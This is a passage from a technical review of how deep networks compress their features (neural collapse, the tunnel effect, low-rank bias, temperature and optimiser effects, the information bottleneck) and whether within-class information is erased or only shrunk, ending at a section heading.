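*Deep Neural Collapse Is Provably Optimal for the Deep Unconstrained Features Model* (Súkeník, Mondelli and Lampert, 2023) extends the unconstrained features model by placing several layers after the free features. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, and every layer except the last then replaces negative values with zero (ReLU). The loss is the squared error plus a penalty on the squared size of the free features and of every weight matrix.

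For two classes, they prove that the optimum shows collapse throughout these layers, at any depth, unless the penalties are so strong that setting everything to zero is better. At the collapsed optimum, within-class variability is exactly zero. The layers have no constant terms, so the class means after ReLU become perpendicular to each other instead of forming a simplex.

They also tested whether a real encoder could produce the features the model assumes. They optimised a small model until it reached neural collapse, attached its layers to an untrained ResNet20 and trained only the ResNet on CIFAR-10. Collapse returned in the attached layers, so here too the encoder adapted to fixed upper layers.

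With more classes the result changes. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, show that full deep collapse is no longer the best solution when the model has three layers and at least ten classes, or at least four layers and at least six classes. The reason is easiest to see if the layers are linear. Suppose a signal has to come out with strength s after passing through L matrices, counting the free features as the first. The cheapest way is to give each matrix the same strength, s^(1/L). The total penalty is then proportional to

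L · s^(2/L)

With a single matrix, a faint direction with s = 0.01 adds only 0.0001 times as much to the penalty as a direction with s = 1. With two matrices it adds 0.01 times as much, and with ten about 0.40 times as much. As L grows, s^(2/L) approaches 1 for every direction with s > 0, so the penalty depends almost entirely on how many directions are present. In a deep network, keeping even a faint trace of the background in its own direction therefore adds a large penalty.

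This is probably the best theoretical argument that depth itself encourages a network to drop variation it doesn't need. The same pressure also acts on the class means. Full deep collapse uses one direction per class in every layer, and the 2024 paper constructs a solution that uses fewer. In that solution each class corresponds to a pair chosen from r items. Five items give ten pairs, so ten classes can share five directions in the intermediate layers. The last ReLU bends these features back into ten independent directions, which the readout needs to tell the classes apart. In general r items serve r(r − 1)/2 classes, so the number of directions grows only with the square root of the number of classes C. As C grows, the loss of this solution relative to that of full collapse shrinks at least as fast as

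C^((3 − L)/(2(L + 1)))

up to a constant factor. With seven layers, that is C^(−1/4).

The low-rank solution has zero within-class variability, but its class means are not perpendicular. Súkeník and colleagues prove that zero within-class variability in the last layer's features is still optimal for any number of classes and layers. In this theory, then, within-class collapse holds in more cases than the symmetric arrangement of the means.

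Training doesn't always reach the optimum. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, strong weight decay, a high learning rate or a narrow network led to solutions of very low rank. Weak weight decay, a low learning rate or a wide network led to higher ranks, and often to full deep collapse, even where a better solution existed. Súkeník and colleagues conclude that deep collapse with many classes results from the path optimisation takes, not from the quality of the solution.

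The theory only partly fits the tunnel. It requires a penalty on every weight matrix, but Masarczyk and colleagues trained their MLPs without weight decay, and those networks had tunnels too. With the settings they list for VGG-19, weight decay would have shrunk the weights by less than 1% by step 75, even allowing for momentum, which amplifies each update. Something else in gradient descent, or in the random starting weights, must contribute to the early fall in rank.

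As in the simpler model, the input plays no part, so the penalty does not apply specifically to irrelevant details. It also gives no reason to drop a spurious feature, because a background that helps to fit the training labels can reduce the training loss by more than it adds to the penalty.

### What a worse probe shows

Most of the evidence that the tunnel loses something comes from probes for classes the network never trained on. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, froze them, and trained probes at each layer to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100. Probe accuracy usually peaked at the last layer before the tunnel, then declined along with the numerical rank. In ResNet-34, accuracy rose again at layer 29, where the rank also jumped. Networks trained on subsets of CIFAR-100 and probed with CIFAR-10 behaved similarly. When the subset had more classes, the tunnel was shorter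 and the decline started later.

The decline also appeared on other datasets. It was smallest on STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10 but takes its pictures from ImageNet. So the tunnel largely preserved distinctions between the training classes, even in photographs from another source, and did more damage to distinctions the network had not been trained to make.

One could reasonably infer from this that the tunnel removes irrelevant detail, and one caption in the paper describes it as "discarding indiscriminative features". If the features vary substantially along only about ten directions, and the means of ten classes already span nine, the features have little room left to encode lighting or scenery.

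But a fall in probe accuracy shows only that some variation became harder for that probe to detect, and the variation may still be there. Masarczyk and colleagues trained their probes for 30 passes using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001. Adam seldom moves a weight by much more than the learning rate in one step. Ten classes of CIFAR-100 provide 5,000 training images, or ten batches at their batch size, so a probe would get about 300 steps and each weight could move by roughly 0.3. If the tunnel has made the features vary little along one direction compared with the others, a probe trained this way could miss that variation, while one trained for longer or on rescaled features might not.

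The probes also don't show which kind of variation the tunnel affected. Telling apart ten unfamiliar classes depends on many properties, such as shape, texture and colour, and accuracy can fall because the features carry less information about any one of them. A network trained on cows and camels might lose the details that distinguish kinds of flower and still encode whether an animal stands on grass or sand. If most of the training cows stood on grass, the background could even lie along the direction that separates the two animals, which the tunnel is most likely to preserve. Testing whether the tunnel removes the background would require a probe for the background or pairs of images that differ only in background, and the tunnel experiments used neither.

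## How data, architecture and training change the compression

Masarczyk and colleagues found a tunnel in every network they tested, but they trained them all on 32 × 32 pixel images with at most a hundred classes. If depth itself causes the compression, tunnels should also appear in networks trained on larger and more varied images. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested this by training 64 networks under different conditions.

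### How strong a tunnel is

Harun and colleagues trained 52 of the networks on ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, or on parts of that subset, and the other 12 on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The networks included VGGs, ResNets and vision transformers (ViTs), which treat an image as a sequence of patches. At every layer, they trained linear probes for the network's own classes and for eight other datasets, with subjects such as birds, aircraft and flowers, for a total of 8,604 probes.

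The original definition of a tunnel depends only on how well a probe recognises the training classes. Harun and colleagues instead measure the loss on the other datasets directly, as the percentage of OOD accuracy that a network retains:

r = 100 × a_p / a_m

Here a_m is the probe accuracy at the best layer, and a_p is the probe accuracy at the penultimate layer, the last one before the readout. If a_m is 50% and a_p is 40%, the network retains 80% of its best probe accuracy.

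Of the 64 networks, 39 had strong tunnels (below 80% retained, averaged over the eight datasets), 13 had medium ones (80–90%), 8 had weak ones (90–95%) and 4 had negligible ones (at least 95%). Forty of the networks were trained on 32 × 32 images and half were trained without augmentation. Both conditions tend to strengthen tunnels, so these counts do not estimate how common tunnels are in practice.

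The layers of a tunnel in this sense are not always redundant. One network, VGGm-17, was a 17-layer VGG modified to accept images of any size. When it was trained on 32 × 32 ImageNet-100 images, OOD accuracy began to fall at layer 9, but the probe for the training classes did not reach 95% of its final accuracy until layer 14. The layers in between still improved classification of the training classes while making the features less useful for other classes.

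### Changing one condition at a time

Harun and colleagues then compared pairs of networks that differed mainly in one respect. The last column of the table gives the effect size as Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a randomly chosen result from one group is higher than one from the other, minus the chance that it is lower. They consider values of 0.474 or more large.

| Change | Retained before | Retained after | Cliff's delta |
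|---|---|---|---|
| Add augmentation | 64.26% | 78.41% | 0.370 |
| Replace VGGm-11 with VGGm-17 | 89.19% | 69.41% | 0.539 |
| Remove early spatial reduction | 64.85% | 84.40% | 0.531 |
| Replace CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 | 35.81% | 73.42% | 0.758 |

The augmentation was random cropping and horizontal flipping. Some of the augmented networks also trained for less time, such as the smaller ViT, which had 40 passes through the data with augmentation and 100 without. Training time can't explain the whole effect, because VGGm-17 and ResNet-34 each had the same number of passes with and without augmentation. On 32 × 32 ImageNet-100 images, augmentation raised retention from 46.15% to 66.00% in VGGm-17 and from 38.52% to 68.55% in ResNet-34.

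This result is hard to reconcile with the view that compression reflects invariance. Cropping and flipping are a standard way to teach a network to disregard position and orientation. If compression were a sign of that learning, augmentation should have strengthened the tunnel, but it weakened it. Harun and colleagues did not measure whether the augmented networks were more invariant to crops and flips, but the result gives no reason to use tunnel strength as a proxy for invariance.

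The spatial reduction in the table comes from max-pooling, which replaces each small patch of a layer's output with its largest value. VGGm pools five times, halving the height and width each time, so a 32 × 32 image shrinks to a single position. The modified version skips the first two poolings and ends with a 4 × 4 grid. Both versions have the same number of layers and parameters. In the 11-layer networks, the original had a tunnel from layer 7 to layer 10, and the modified version had none. At a fixed depth, the tunnel in this network therefore depended on how early the network discarded spatial detail.

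In the most direct test of depth, VGGm-17 retained much less than VGGm-11. But VGGm-17 also has about twice as many parameters (20.08 million against 9.46 million), so the comparison does not isolate depth. Masarczyk and colleagues had suggested that tunnels come mainly from having too many parameters. When Harun and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all their variables together, the ratio of parameters to training images had a minor effect. The number of classes mattered most for retention, followed by augmentation.

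Datasets with more classes usually also have more images, so Harun and colleagues varied the two separately. When they trained VGGm-11 on 10,000 images from 10, 50 or 100 classes, the tunnel weakened greatly as the number of classes rose. Keeping 100 classes and raising the images per class from 100 to 700 had a relatively small effect. The small effect of adding images agrees with the 2023 experiments, in which VGG-19 had equally long tunnels on CIFAR-10 and the much larger CINIC-10. More classes probably weaken the tunnel because the means of 100 classes can span many more directions than the means of 10, so even tightly compressed features can keep more of the distinctions that matter to other tasks.

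### Larger images, with an exception

Larger images helped less consistently. On ImageNet-100, going from 32 × 32 to 64 × 64 pixels had a negligible effect on retention, and going to 224 × 224 had a small one (a Cliff's delta of 0.198). The average combines large effects in opposite directions. Without augmentation, the larger images raised retention in ResNet-18 from 41.29% to 80.79%, but lowered it in the smaller ViT from 95.25% to 63.56%. With augmentation, the ViT retained more than 93% at either size.

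The ViT results also show that retention can be high even when the features are not good, because it only measures how much of the best layer's accuracy the later layers preserve. The ViT's penultimate layer had an average OOD accuracy of about 32% whether the model was trained on small or large images. Its best layer reached about 34% on small images and 47% on large ones, as calculated from the reported accuracies and retention. The ViT trained on small images therefore retained nearly all of its best layer's accuracy partly because that accuracy was low to begin with.

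Harun and colleagues also computed numerical rank for VGGm-17. It fell steeply after the extractor with small images but stayed much higher with large ones. At least in this network, the weaker tunnel did coincide with weaker compression.

They also tested eight widely used networks that other groups had trained on the full ImageNet. Four ViTs and two ConvNeXts, a more recent type of convolutional network, each retained more than 95%. The other two, both ResNet-50s, retained 82.00% and 86.20%. The paper calls their tunnels weak, but they are medium by its own thresholds. The losses also varied by dataset. The ResNet-50 at 82.00% retained 99.82% on STL-10, whose classes are broad and familiar, but only 37.30% on a dataset of aircraft models. An encoder can therefore appear to have almost no tunnel on one task and a severe one on another. The results show that large networks can avoid tunnels,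 but the eight networks differ in architecture, augmentation and training method, so the comparison can't isolate which of these prevents them.

### Swapping tunnels between tasks

Both groups also tested whether a tunnel is specific to the task it was trained on. They trained a network on one set of classes and then on another, saving the extractor, tunnel and readout after each stage. They then combined the extractor from one stage with the tunnel from the other. Masarczyk and colleagues used VGG-19 and two tasks of five CIFAR-10 classes each. Harun and colleagues used ResNet-18 and two tasks of fifty ImageNet-100 classes each, and they located the tunnel using the original definition.

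| Accuracy | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100, 32 × 32 | ImageNet-100, 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, matching tunnel | 92.04% | 64.04% | 74.36% |
| Task 1, tunnel from task 2 | 92.5% | 37.64% | 54.32% |
| Task 2, matching tunnel | 93.94% | 68.16% | 78.00% |
| Task 2, tunnel from task 1 | 93.72% | 23.84% | 46.08% |

The swap barely reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowered it by 20 to 44 percentage points on ImageNet-100. The two studies also got opposite results in a second experiment. A network that learns task 2 becomes much worse at task 1, but retraining on task 1 can recover some of the lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a new readout recovered 74.4% accuracy when placed directly on the second extractor, but only 56.1% with the first tunnel in between. On ImageNet-100 with small images, retraining recovered 45.60% without the first tunnel and 51.40% with it.

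The studies differ in architecture, optimiser, augmentation and number of classes, so we cannot tell which difference matters. Tunnel length may contribute. VGG-19's tunnel takes up more than half the network and its weights barely change during training, so the two tunnels that Masarczyk and colleagues swapped may have been nearly identical. Harun and colleagues swapped only the last three or four layers before the readout. Even on CIFAR-10, the tunnels were not fully interchangeable. When Masarczyk and colleagues gave the first task more classes than the second, the first task's tunnel worked for both tasks, but the second task's tunnel worked poorly for the first task.

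Taken at face value, the CIFAR-10 result is evidence against the idea that a tunnel learns which details are irrelevant. If the same tunnel works equally well for two tasks, it cannot be selecting which details to discard for each one. The extractor must determine this by encoding class differences in directions that the tunnel preserves. On ImageNet-100, the late layers could be selecting which details to discard, but they also perform computation needed for classification.

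### A hypothesis about diversity

Based on these results, Harun and colleagues revise the tunnel hypothesis. In their version, the first K layers of a network still form the extractor and the rest form the tunnel, but K is proportional to the diversity of the training inputs. With enough diversity, the extractor takes up the whole network, leaving no tunnel.

This hypothesis fits the results for augmentation and number of classes, and it would explain why added layers in the 2023 experiments lengthened only the tunnel. But it does not define "diversity" precisely enough to calculate K. Adding classes, cropping images and raising the resolution all count as diversity, although higher resolution makes an image more detailed rather than more diverse. If resolution counts, the ViTs trained without augmentation contradict the hypothesis. The pooling experiment is a problem under any definition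 of diversity, because VGGm-11 had a tunnel with early pooling and none without it, on the same images. The hypothesis also does not explain how varied inputs would weaken compression.

It also leaves out the training procedure. Harun and colleagues trained all 64 networks with the AdamW optimiser and the same kind of loss. Later work varied the optimiser and the loss.

### Temperature and the size of the scores

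A classifier trained with cross-entropy turns its class scores s_c into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_c = exp(s_c / T) / Σ_k exp(s_k / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the network gives cow a score of 3 and camel a score of 1. The probability of cow is then 0.88 at T = 1, but only 0.505 at T = 100. Raising the temperature has the same effect as shrinking all the scores, so a network trained at a high temperature needs much larger scores to fit its labels.

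In *Unpacking Softmax*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025) traced how networks do this. Each layer's weight matrix amplifies some directions more than others. Scores grow fastest when the features entering a layer lie along the direction the layer amplifies most. This alignment appeared early in networks trained at high temperature, first for a single direction and later for a few more, but it hardly appeared in an MLP trained at the normal temperature.

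Small differences in amplification then compound across layers. Suppose two directions start equally strong, and each of ten layers multiplies the first by 1.5 and leaves the second unchanged. The first ends up about 58 times as strong as the second, with more than 3,000 times the variance. The 2023 tunnel experiments set the cutoff for numerical rank at one thousandth of the largest variance, so the second direction would no longer count, although it has not shrunk.

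The imbalance also sustains itself. The gradient for a layer's weights is a product of two matrices, one of which contains the features entering the layer, so the gradient's rank cannot exceed the rank of those features. Once the features occupy few directions, the updates do too, and the network has trouble learning to use others.

The 2025 paper measures the effect by comparing ordinary networks with networks whose class scores start small because of a high temperature. The OOD loss in the table is how far the final layer falls short of the best layer, roughly 100% minus retention. Score rank is the number of directions in which the class scores vary.

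| Network and data | OOD loss, ordinary | OOD loss, small scores | Score rank, ordinary | Score rank, small scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 16% | 51% | 99 | 72 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-100 | 5% | 50% | 99 | 27 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 5% | 22% | 947 | 128 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 58% | 53% | 73 | 45 |

So a ResNet-50 with almost no tunnel develops a strong one at a higher temperature, even with the same layers and images. A rank of 27 is also too low for neural collapse, because the symmetric arrangement of a hundred class means needs 99 dimensions. This kind of compression therefore reduces the differences between classes as well as the variation within them.

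Raising the temperature changes VGG-19 little because the network is already compressed at the normal temperature. Before training, its scores are orders of magnitude smaller than the ResNets'. When Masarczyk and colleagues lowered its temperature to match the starting scores of a ResNet-18, the compression weakened or moved to later layers, though the two networks still learned different solutions. VGG-19 provided some of the clearest evidence for the tunnel effect in the original experiments, so small starting scores may have caused part of the apparent effect of depth.

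Experiments on eight-layer MLPs support this. Networks with smaller initial weights had smaller scores before training and features of lower rank after it. Adjusting the temperature to equalise the starting scores made the final ranks nearly identical. Layer normalisation, which rescales the features inside the network, prevented the collapse even when the scores started small.

This mechanism could also explain why tunnels form so early and even without weight decay, which the low-rank theory left open. Alignment acts from the start of training and does not require weight decay. It is less certain how general the mechanism is. The OOD losses mostly come from a single outside dataset per network, such as photographs of house numbers for the CIFAR networks. With squared error instead of cross-entropy, raising the temperature increased the OOD loss of ResNet-34 only from 10% to 20%.

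### How the optimiser applies weight decay

*Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* examines how the optimiser applies weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. Coupled weight decay adds this pull to the gradient before the optimiser processes it, while decoupled weight decay shrinks the weights in a separate step. The two are equivalent for plain gradient descent but differ in Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient by its recent typical size and so rescales a coupled pull too. AdamW is Adam with decoupled weight decay.

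The paper's theory uses the fact that under neural collapse the readout's weight vectors align with the centred class means, which add up to zero, so the weight vectors must add up to zero too. The size of the weight vectors' sum, which the paper calls NC0, shows whether this holds. Under cross-entropy the gradients for the weight vectors also add up to zero, so gradient descent without weight decay never changes the sum. Weight decay shrinks it exponentially, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay.

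Adaptive optimisers break this balance. The paper analyses a simplified one that keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, with features fixed in the fully collapsed arrangement. With ten classes, each feature has one negative gradient entry and nine positive ones. The actual entries cancel because the negative one is nine times as large, but their signs add up to 8. Every step now pushes the sum of the weight vectors away from zero. Decoupled weight decay only balances the push, and NC0, in squared form, settles at

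(C − 2)² / λ²

for C classes. Coupled weight decay can reverse the sign of an entry once the weights have grown large, so with a suitably falling learning rate the sum can return to zero.

To test this on real networks, the study trained ResNet9 and VGG9 on three small-image datasets with six optimisers and many settings. Of 3,888 runs, about 2,500 reached 99% training accuracy. In one representative comparison on Fashion-MNIST, NC1 ended at 0.04 with Adam and 0.20 with AdamW, while NC3, the misalignment between readout and class means, ended at 0.29 with Adam and 0.78 with AdamW. The study also blended the two optimisers on MNIST, keeping total weight decay fixed. As the share of coupled weight decay, the form Adam uses, rose, the measures of collapse improved smoothly and validation accuracy barely changed.

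AdamW can shrink the variation within classes, which is the part of neural collapse that concerns nuisance variables. The paper concludes that AdamW does not produce neural collapse, but this is right only for the full pattern. Among the runs with the best alignment for each optimiser, AdamW reached an NC1 of 0.01, lower than Adam's 0.04, while its readout stayed misaligned. In the Fashion-MNIST comparison, NC1 fell by more than 95% from its initial value under all six optimisers, though how far the features contracted depended on the optimiser.

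Momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, had a similar effect. Two runs of ordinary gradient descent with different momentum reached almost the same training loss but clearly different degrees of collapse. A good fit to the training data therefore does not determine how compressed the features are.

The study measured only the last layer, so it does not show how the optimiser affects tunnels. But all 39 strong tunnels that Harun and colleagues found were in networks trained with AdamW, which uses decoupled weight decay, so strong tunnels do not require the coupled weight decay that full neural collapse seems to need.

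### What depth contributes

Extra layers lower OOD accuracy much more in some settings than in others. On 32 × 32 ImageNet-100 images without augmentation, VGGm-11 and VGGm-17 both classified about 52% of test images correctly, but the extra layers lowered the average OOD accuracy of the penultimate layer from 36.68% to 22.36%. On 224 × 224 images with augmentation, the same extra layers raised classification accuracy from 83.02% to 86.28% and lowered OOD accuracy only from 53.92% to 51.91%. Each figure comes from a single network, so small differences mean little, but the gap between a 14-point drop and a 2-point drop is hard to attribute to chance.

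Depth seems mainly to amplify compression by giving it more layers in which to build up. If the data and training set-up lead each layer to favour a few directions, adding layers strengthens the effect. If the task needs many directions, or normalisation and large starting scores keep them in use, even a deep network can have hardly any tunnel. What a network compresses, and how strongly, depends on the labels, images, architecture and training, so a designer can change the strength of the compression considerably without changing the number of layers.

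## Whether within-class information is erased or only made small

We can know how strongly a network compresses its features without knowing whether it erases the detail within a class or only shrinks it. The features of a cow on grass and a cow on sand may become identical, or they may keep a tiny difference that a good decoder can still read. The case for erasure comes mainly from information theory, which uses the mutual information I(z;n) to measure how much the features z reveal about a nuisance n, such as the background. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, in bits or nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It is zero only if the two are independent.

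### From limited information to invariance

In *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, Achille and Soatto argue that a network can become invariant to nuisances that nobody listed in advance, provided something limits the total information in its features. Suppose the features are sufficient, meaning that they keep everything the image x reveals about the label y. Suppose also that the nuisance is independent of the label and affects the features only through the image. Then

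I(z;x) ≥ I(z;y,n) = I(z;n) + I(z;y|n) ≥ I(z;n) + I(x;y)

The first step holds because the label and the nuisance can reach the features only through the image. The last holds because learning the value of an independent nuisance cannot make the features less informative about the label. Rearranging gives

I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(x;y)

The right-hand side is the information the features contain beyond what is needed to predict the label. If the features contain 5 bits about the image and the label accounts for 1, they can contain at most 4 bits about any nuisance. If the right-hand side is zero, the features are independent of every such nuisance. The argument does not apply to spurious features, because they are not independent of the label.

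Stacking layers helps make features insensitive to nuisances because no layer can restore information about the image that an earlier layer lost. If the last layer's features are still sufficient, they are at least as insensitive to nuisances as the features before them. But this doesn't guarantee that sensitivity falls with depth. A layer that halves every feature loses no information, since the next layer can double them again. To lose information, a layer has to merge different inputs, as pooling does, or add noise, as dropout does when it randomly switches units off during training. Achille and Soatto also warn that adding layers makes it harder to train a network whose last layer is sufficient.

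They connect the argument to training by adding a penalty to the loss:

cross-entropy + β I(w;D)

Here I(w;D) is the information that the weights w contain about the training set D. Training multiplies each weight by random noise, and a larger β favours stronger noise. For one linear layer with many uncorrelated inputs, the information per feature is at most about

−½ ln(1 − e^(−α))

where α is the strength of the noise. That is 2.3 nats at α = 0.01 and 0.23 nats at α = 1. As the noise disappears, the limit goes to infinity, so the guarantee depends entirely on the noise. In a deep network, the tightest limit on any one layer applies to the final features too, though it may be far above the true value. Achille and Soatto add that the initial layers often drop the most information while the final layers let most of it through, which would leave little for a tunnel to erase.

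Most networks train without this penalty. Achille and Soatto argue that stochastic gradient descent has a similar effect because it tends to find flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Such weights can be stored less precisely, so they need to contain less information about the training set. This biases ordinary training towards invariance, but only under conditions that a given network may not meet. A deployed network also usually has fixed weights and no noise.

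### The occluded digits

To test the theory, Achille and Soatto put ten small squares at random positions on each MNIST digit. The positions did not depend on the digit, so the squares were a nuisance in the strict sense. They trained classifiers with different values of β and took the features of the last convolutional layer. For each classifier, they then trained a second network, the discriminator, to predict whether a feature vector and a pattern of squares came from the same image. If the features contain no information about the squares, the discriminator can do no better than chance. Otherwise, its average log-odds on matching pairs estimate I(z;n).

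As β rose, the estimate fell, but the information about the digit stayed constant. In a similar experiment, a generator learned to rebuild photographs of faces from the features of a network that classified 40 attributes. With a larger β, the rebuilt faces kept traits such as hair colour and expression, but the generator produced new backgrounds.

Both experiments show that nuisance information became harder to extract. Like a failed probe, this does not prove that the information was gone, and Achille and Soatto say nothing guarantees the quality of their estimate. The classifiers also had noisy weights and an explicit penalty on information, so the results are weak evidence about what depth does in an ordinary network.

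### The information bottleneck dispute

A stronger claim for erasure in ordinary networks came from work on the information bottleneck, the idea that good features keep what they need to predict the label and as little else about the input as possible. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications to Deep Learning* (2021) describes the central experiment, which tracked a small network with tanh activations. The measured information about both input and label rose at first. The network then appeared to compress its input, and the researchers credited this compression for deep networks' ability to generalise.

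In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues concluded that three claims do not hold in general: that training has these two phases, that compression causes good generalisation, and that the randomness of stochastic gradient descent causes compression. As *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) recounts, they replaced tanh with ReLU in the same network, and the compression disappeared from every layer except the last, which used a sigmoid. Tanh and sigmoid both flatten out at two extremes, so large inputs give outputs that bunch together there. Saxe and colleagues also reproduced the original compression using gradient descent on the full dataset, which involves no random sampling.

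This question is hard to answer partly because of how information is measured. In a network without noise, the mutual information between the input and continuous features can be infinite regardless of what the network has learned. To get a finite value, researchers group activations into bins or add noise to them, so the result depends on the bin width or noise strength.

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes that the measured compression reflects clustering of inputs with the same label. One of its examples is a two-neuron network with leaky ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and divides negative ones by ten. The inputs 1 to 4 have one label and 5 to 8 another. As the inputs 5 to 8 cluster during training, the measured information falls, so compression does not require an activation that flattens out at both ends. But because leaky ReLU never maps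 two different values to the same one, a decoder could still tell 5 from 8 if there were no noise, so this compression does not erase the differences within the class.

Later measurements left open how common compression is. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that ReLU networks compressed in some runs and not in others, while networks with three other activations that do not flatten out at both ends did compress. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found no compression phase, even with tanh.

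One result from Saxe and colleagues does support selective removal. When only part of the input was relevant to the task, the hidden layers compressed information about the irrelevant part, even though total information about the input could keep rising. This compression happened while the network was fitting its labels, not in a later phase.

### The bottleneck as neural collapse

If clustering explains the measured compression, neural collapse should produce it. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, prove a version of this. They scale the features so that the longest possible feature vector has length 1, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The information beyond what the label needs then satisfies

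I(z;x) − I(z;y) ≤ V/(2σ²)

where V is the average within-class variance of the scaled features. As the classes tighten, the surplus information has to shrink.

They also explain why the compression can come late. In their analysis of gradient descent with squared error, the number of steps needed to fit the training set does not depend on the weight decay λ, but the number needed for collapse grows as 1/λ. In four-layer MLPs trained on MNIST, the estimated surplus information fell along with the within-class variance, and stronger weight decay made both fall sooner. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for true mutual information, so the trend is more trustworthy than the values.

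This makes the bottleneck's compression phase look like neural collapse measured differently. But the theorem shows only that surplus information disappears relative to a given amount of noise, σ, which is weaker than showing that it is erased. The researcher can choose any σ too small to affect the output, and for any fixed V above zero, halving σ quadruples the limit.

### A signal of one thousandth

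A small example shows how much the noise matters. Take the earlier cow and camel features, with the class means still at +1 and −1 on the horizontal axis, but store the background on the vertical axis as ±0.001 instead of ±2. Nothing else varies. The variance within each class is 0.001² = 10⁻⁶ and the squared distance between the means is 4, so

CDNV = (10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁶)/(2 × 4) = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷

NC1 is exactly zero because it again leaves out the vertical axis. By either measure, these features are about as collapsed as those of any real network.

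Yet a probe that checks the sign of the vertical coordinate identifies the background perfectly. If we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the features before probing them, the probe errs when the noise pushes the coordinate across zero. This happens with probability Φ(−0.001/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column gives Sakamoto and Sato's limit for the same features. The background contains only 0.69 nats of information.

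| Noise σ | Probe error | Limit on surplus information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | none |
| 0.0001 | practically 0% | 50 nats |
| 0.001 | 16% | 0.5 nats |
| 0.01 | 46% | 0.005 nats |

The encoder and its collapse scores are the same in every row. At σ = 0.01 the background is almost unreadable, although the noise would have to be 100 times larger for a typical error to match the distance between a class mean and the decision boundary. At σ = 0.0001 the background is as easy to read as the animal.

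The scale of the features also affects the probe's error. If the encoder multiplies all its features by 1,000 and the noise stays at 0.01, the error drops from 46% to almost zero, while CDNV does not change. Repetition also reduces the error. If 400 features each store the background as ±0.001 with independent noise of 0.01, adding them up lowers the error to about 2%, while CDNV is still only 0.0001.

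An ordinary deployed encoder adds no random noise, so rounding may be the main disturbance. Rounding can erase a faint signal, depending on where the signal is stored. The number format bfloat16, common in machine learning, can represent 0.001 quite accurately, but it rounds both 0.999 and 1.001 to 1. A background signal of that size would therefore survive in its own coordinate but be lost if it were added to a coordinate near 1. If the signal survives, a probe designed to detect differences that small can recover it.

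### Recovering ten classes from five labels

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, looked for such residual signals in real networks. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs: airplanes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained a ResNet-18 using only the merged labels. The network did not need to distinguish airplanes from dogs for this task, whereas a language model needs within-class information for its task.

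By the standard measures, the features collapsed into five clusters with nearly symmetric means. But on average two airplanes were still closer together than an airplane and a dog. To find out how much of the original labelling remained, Yang and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Take the last-layer features of the training images and reduce each merged class separately to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep close neighbours together.
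2. Split each merged class into two clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. This gives ten groups without using the original labels.
3. Train a linear probe on the full features to predict the ten groups.
4. Compare the probe's predictions with the original labels of the CIFAR-10 test images. The groups have no names, so try every way of matching them to classes and report the best.

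The probe reached more than 93% accuracy, close to that of the same architecture trained on all ten labels. Choosing the best match cannot explain this accuracy, because clusters unrelated to the original classes would score only about 50%. The two groups within a merged class were still visible after 1,000 passes through the data. The method can find them even if the gap between them is tiny compared with the distance between merged classes, because t-SNE adjusts to the local scale of the data.

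This result also gives a rough lower limit on the information that survived. Each pair contains one class from the first half of CIFAR-10's list (airplane to deer) and one from the second half (dog to truck), in equal numbers. Which half an image's class comes from is therefore one bit of information that is independent of the merged label, so it is a nuisance by Achille and Soatto's definition. A probe that identifies the original class correctly 93% of the time gets the half wrong at most 7% of the time, and by Fano's inequality the features must then contain at least 0.63 bits about it. The network therefore kept most of the information about a strict nuisance even though it collapsed. Achille and Soatto's theorem requires a limit on information, so this result does not contradict it, but it is strong evidence that ordinary training need not impose such a limit.

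Recovery does not always work. DenseNet-121 gave similar results to ResNet-18, but in VGG-18 the representations of airplanes were, on average, about as close to those of dogs as to each other, even early in training. Yang and colleagues could not explain this. Strong compression may be responsible, since VGG-19 compressed unusually strongly in the tunnel experiments. However, average distances would barely change if a small but consistent difference between airplanes and dogs were hidden among larger variation, so a probe trained on the original labels would better test whether VGG-18 had lost the distinction.

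How well merged classes stay separated also depends on how similar they are. When Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, bicycles were mixed with motorcycles in the t-SNE plots, and crabs with lobsters, but bicycles and motorcycles were separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Merging the classes at random produced much clearer separation. A nuisance that changes the image a lot is therefore probably more likely to survive than a subtle one. The learning rate and weight decay also affected how clear the groups were.

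Yang and colleagues prove that this can happen in a network with one hidden layer, trained on four well-separated clusters with two clusters under each label. After a certain number of gradient steps, examples from the same cluster are much closer together than examples from different clusters with the same label. This happens because the hidden units align more with the centres of the clusters than with the noise in individual examples. The theorem covers only a limited stretch of training without weight decay, so it does not show whether the clusters would eventually merge, as the unconstrained features model predicts at the optimum. The 1,000-pass experiment suggests that practical training can stop long before any such merging.

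### Unstable patterns in collapsed classes

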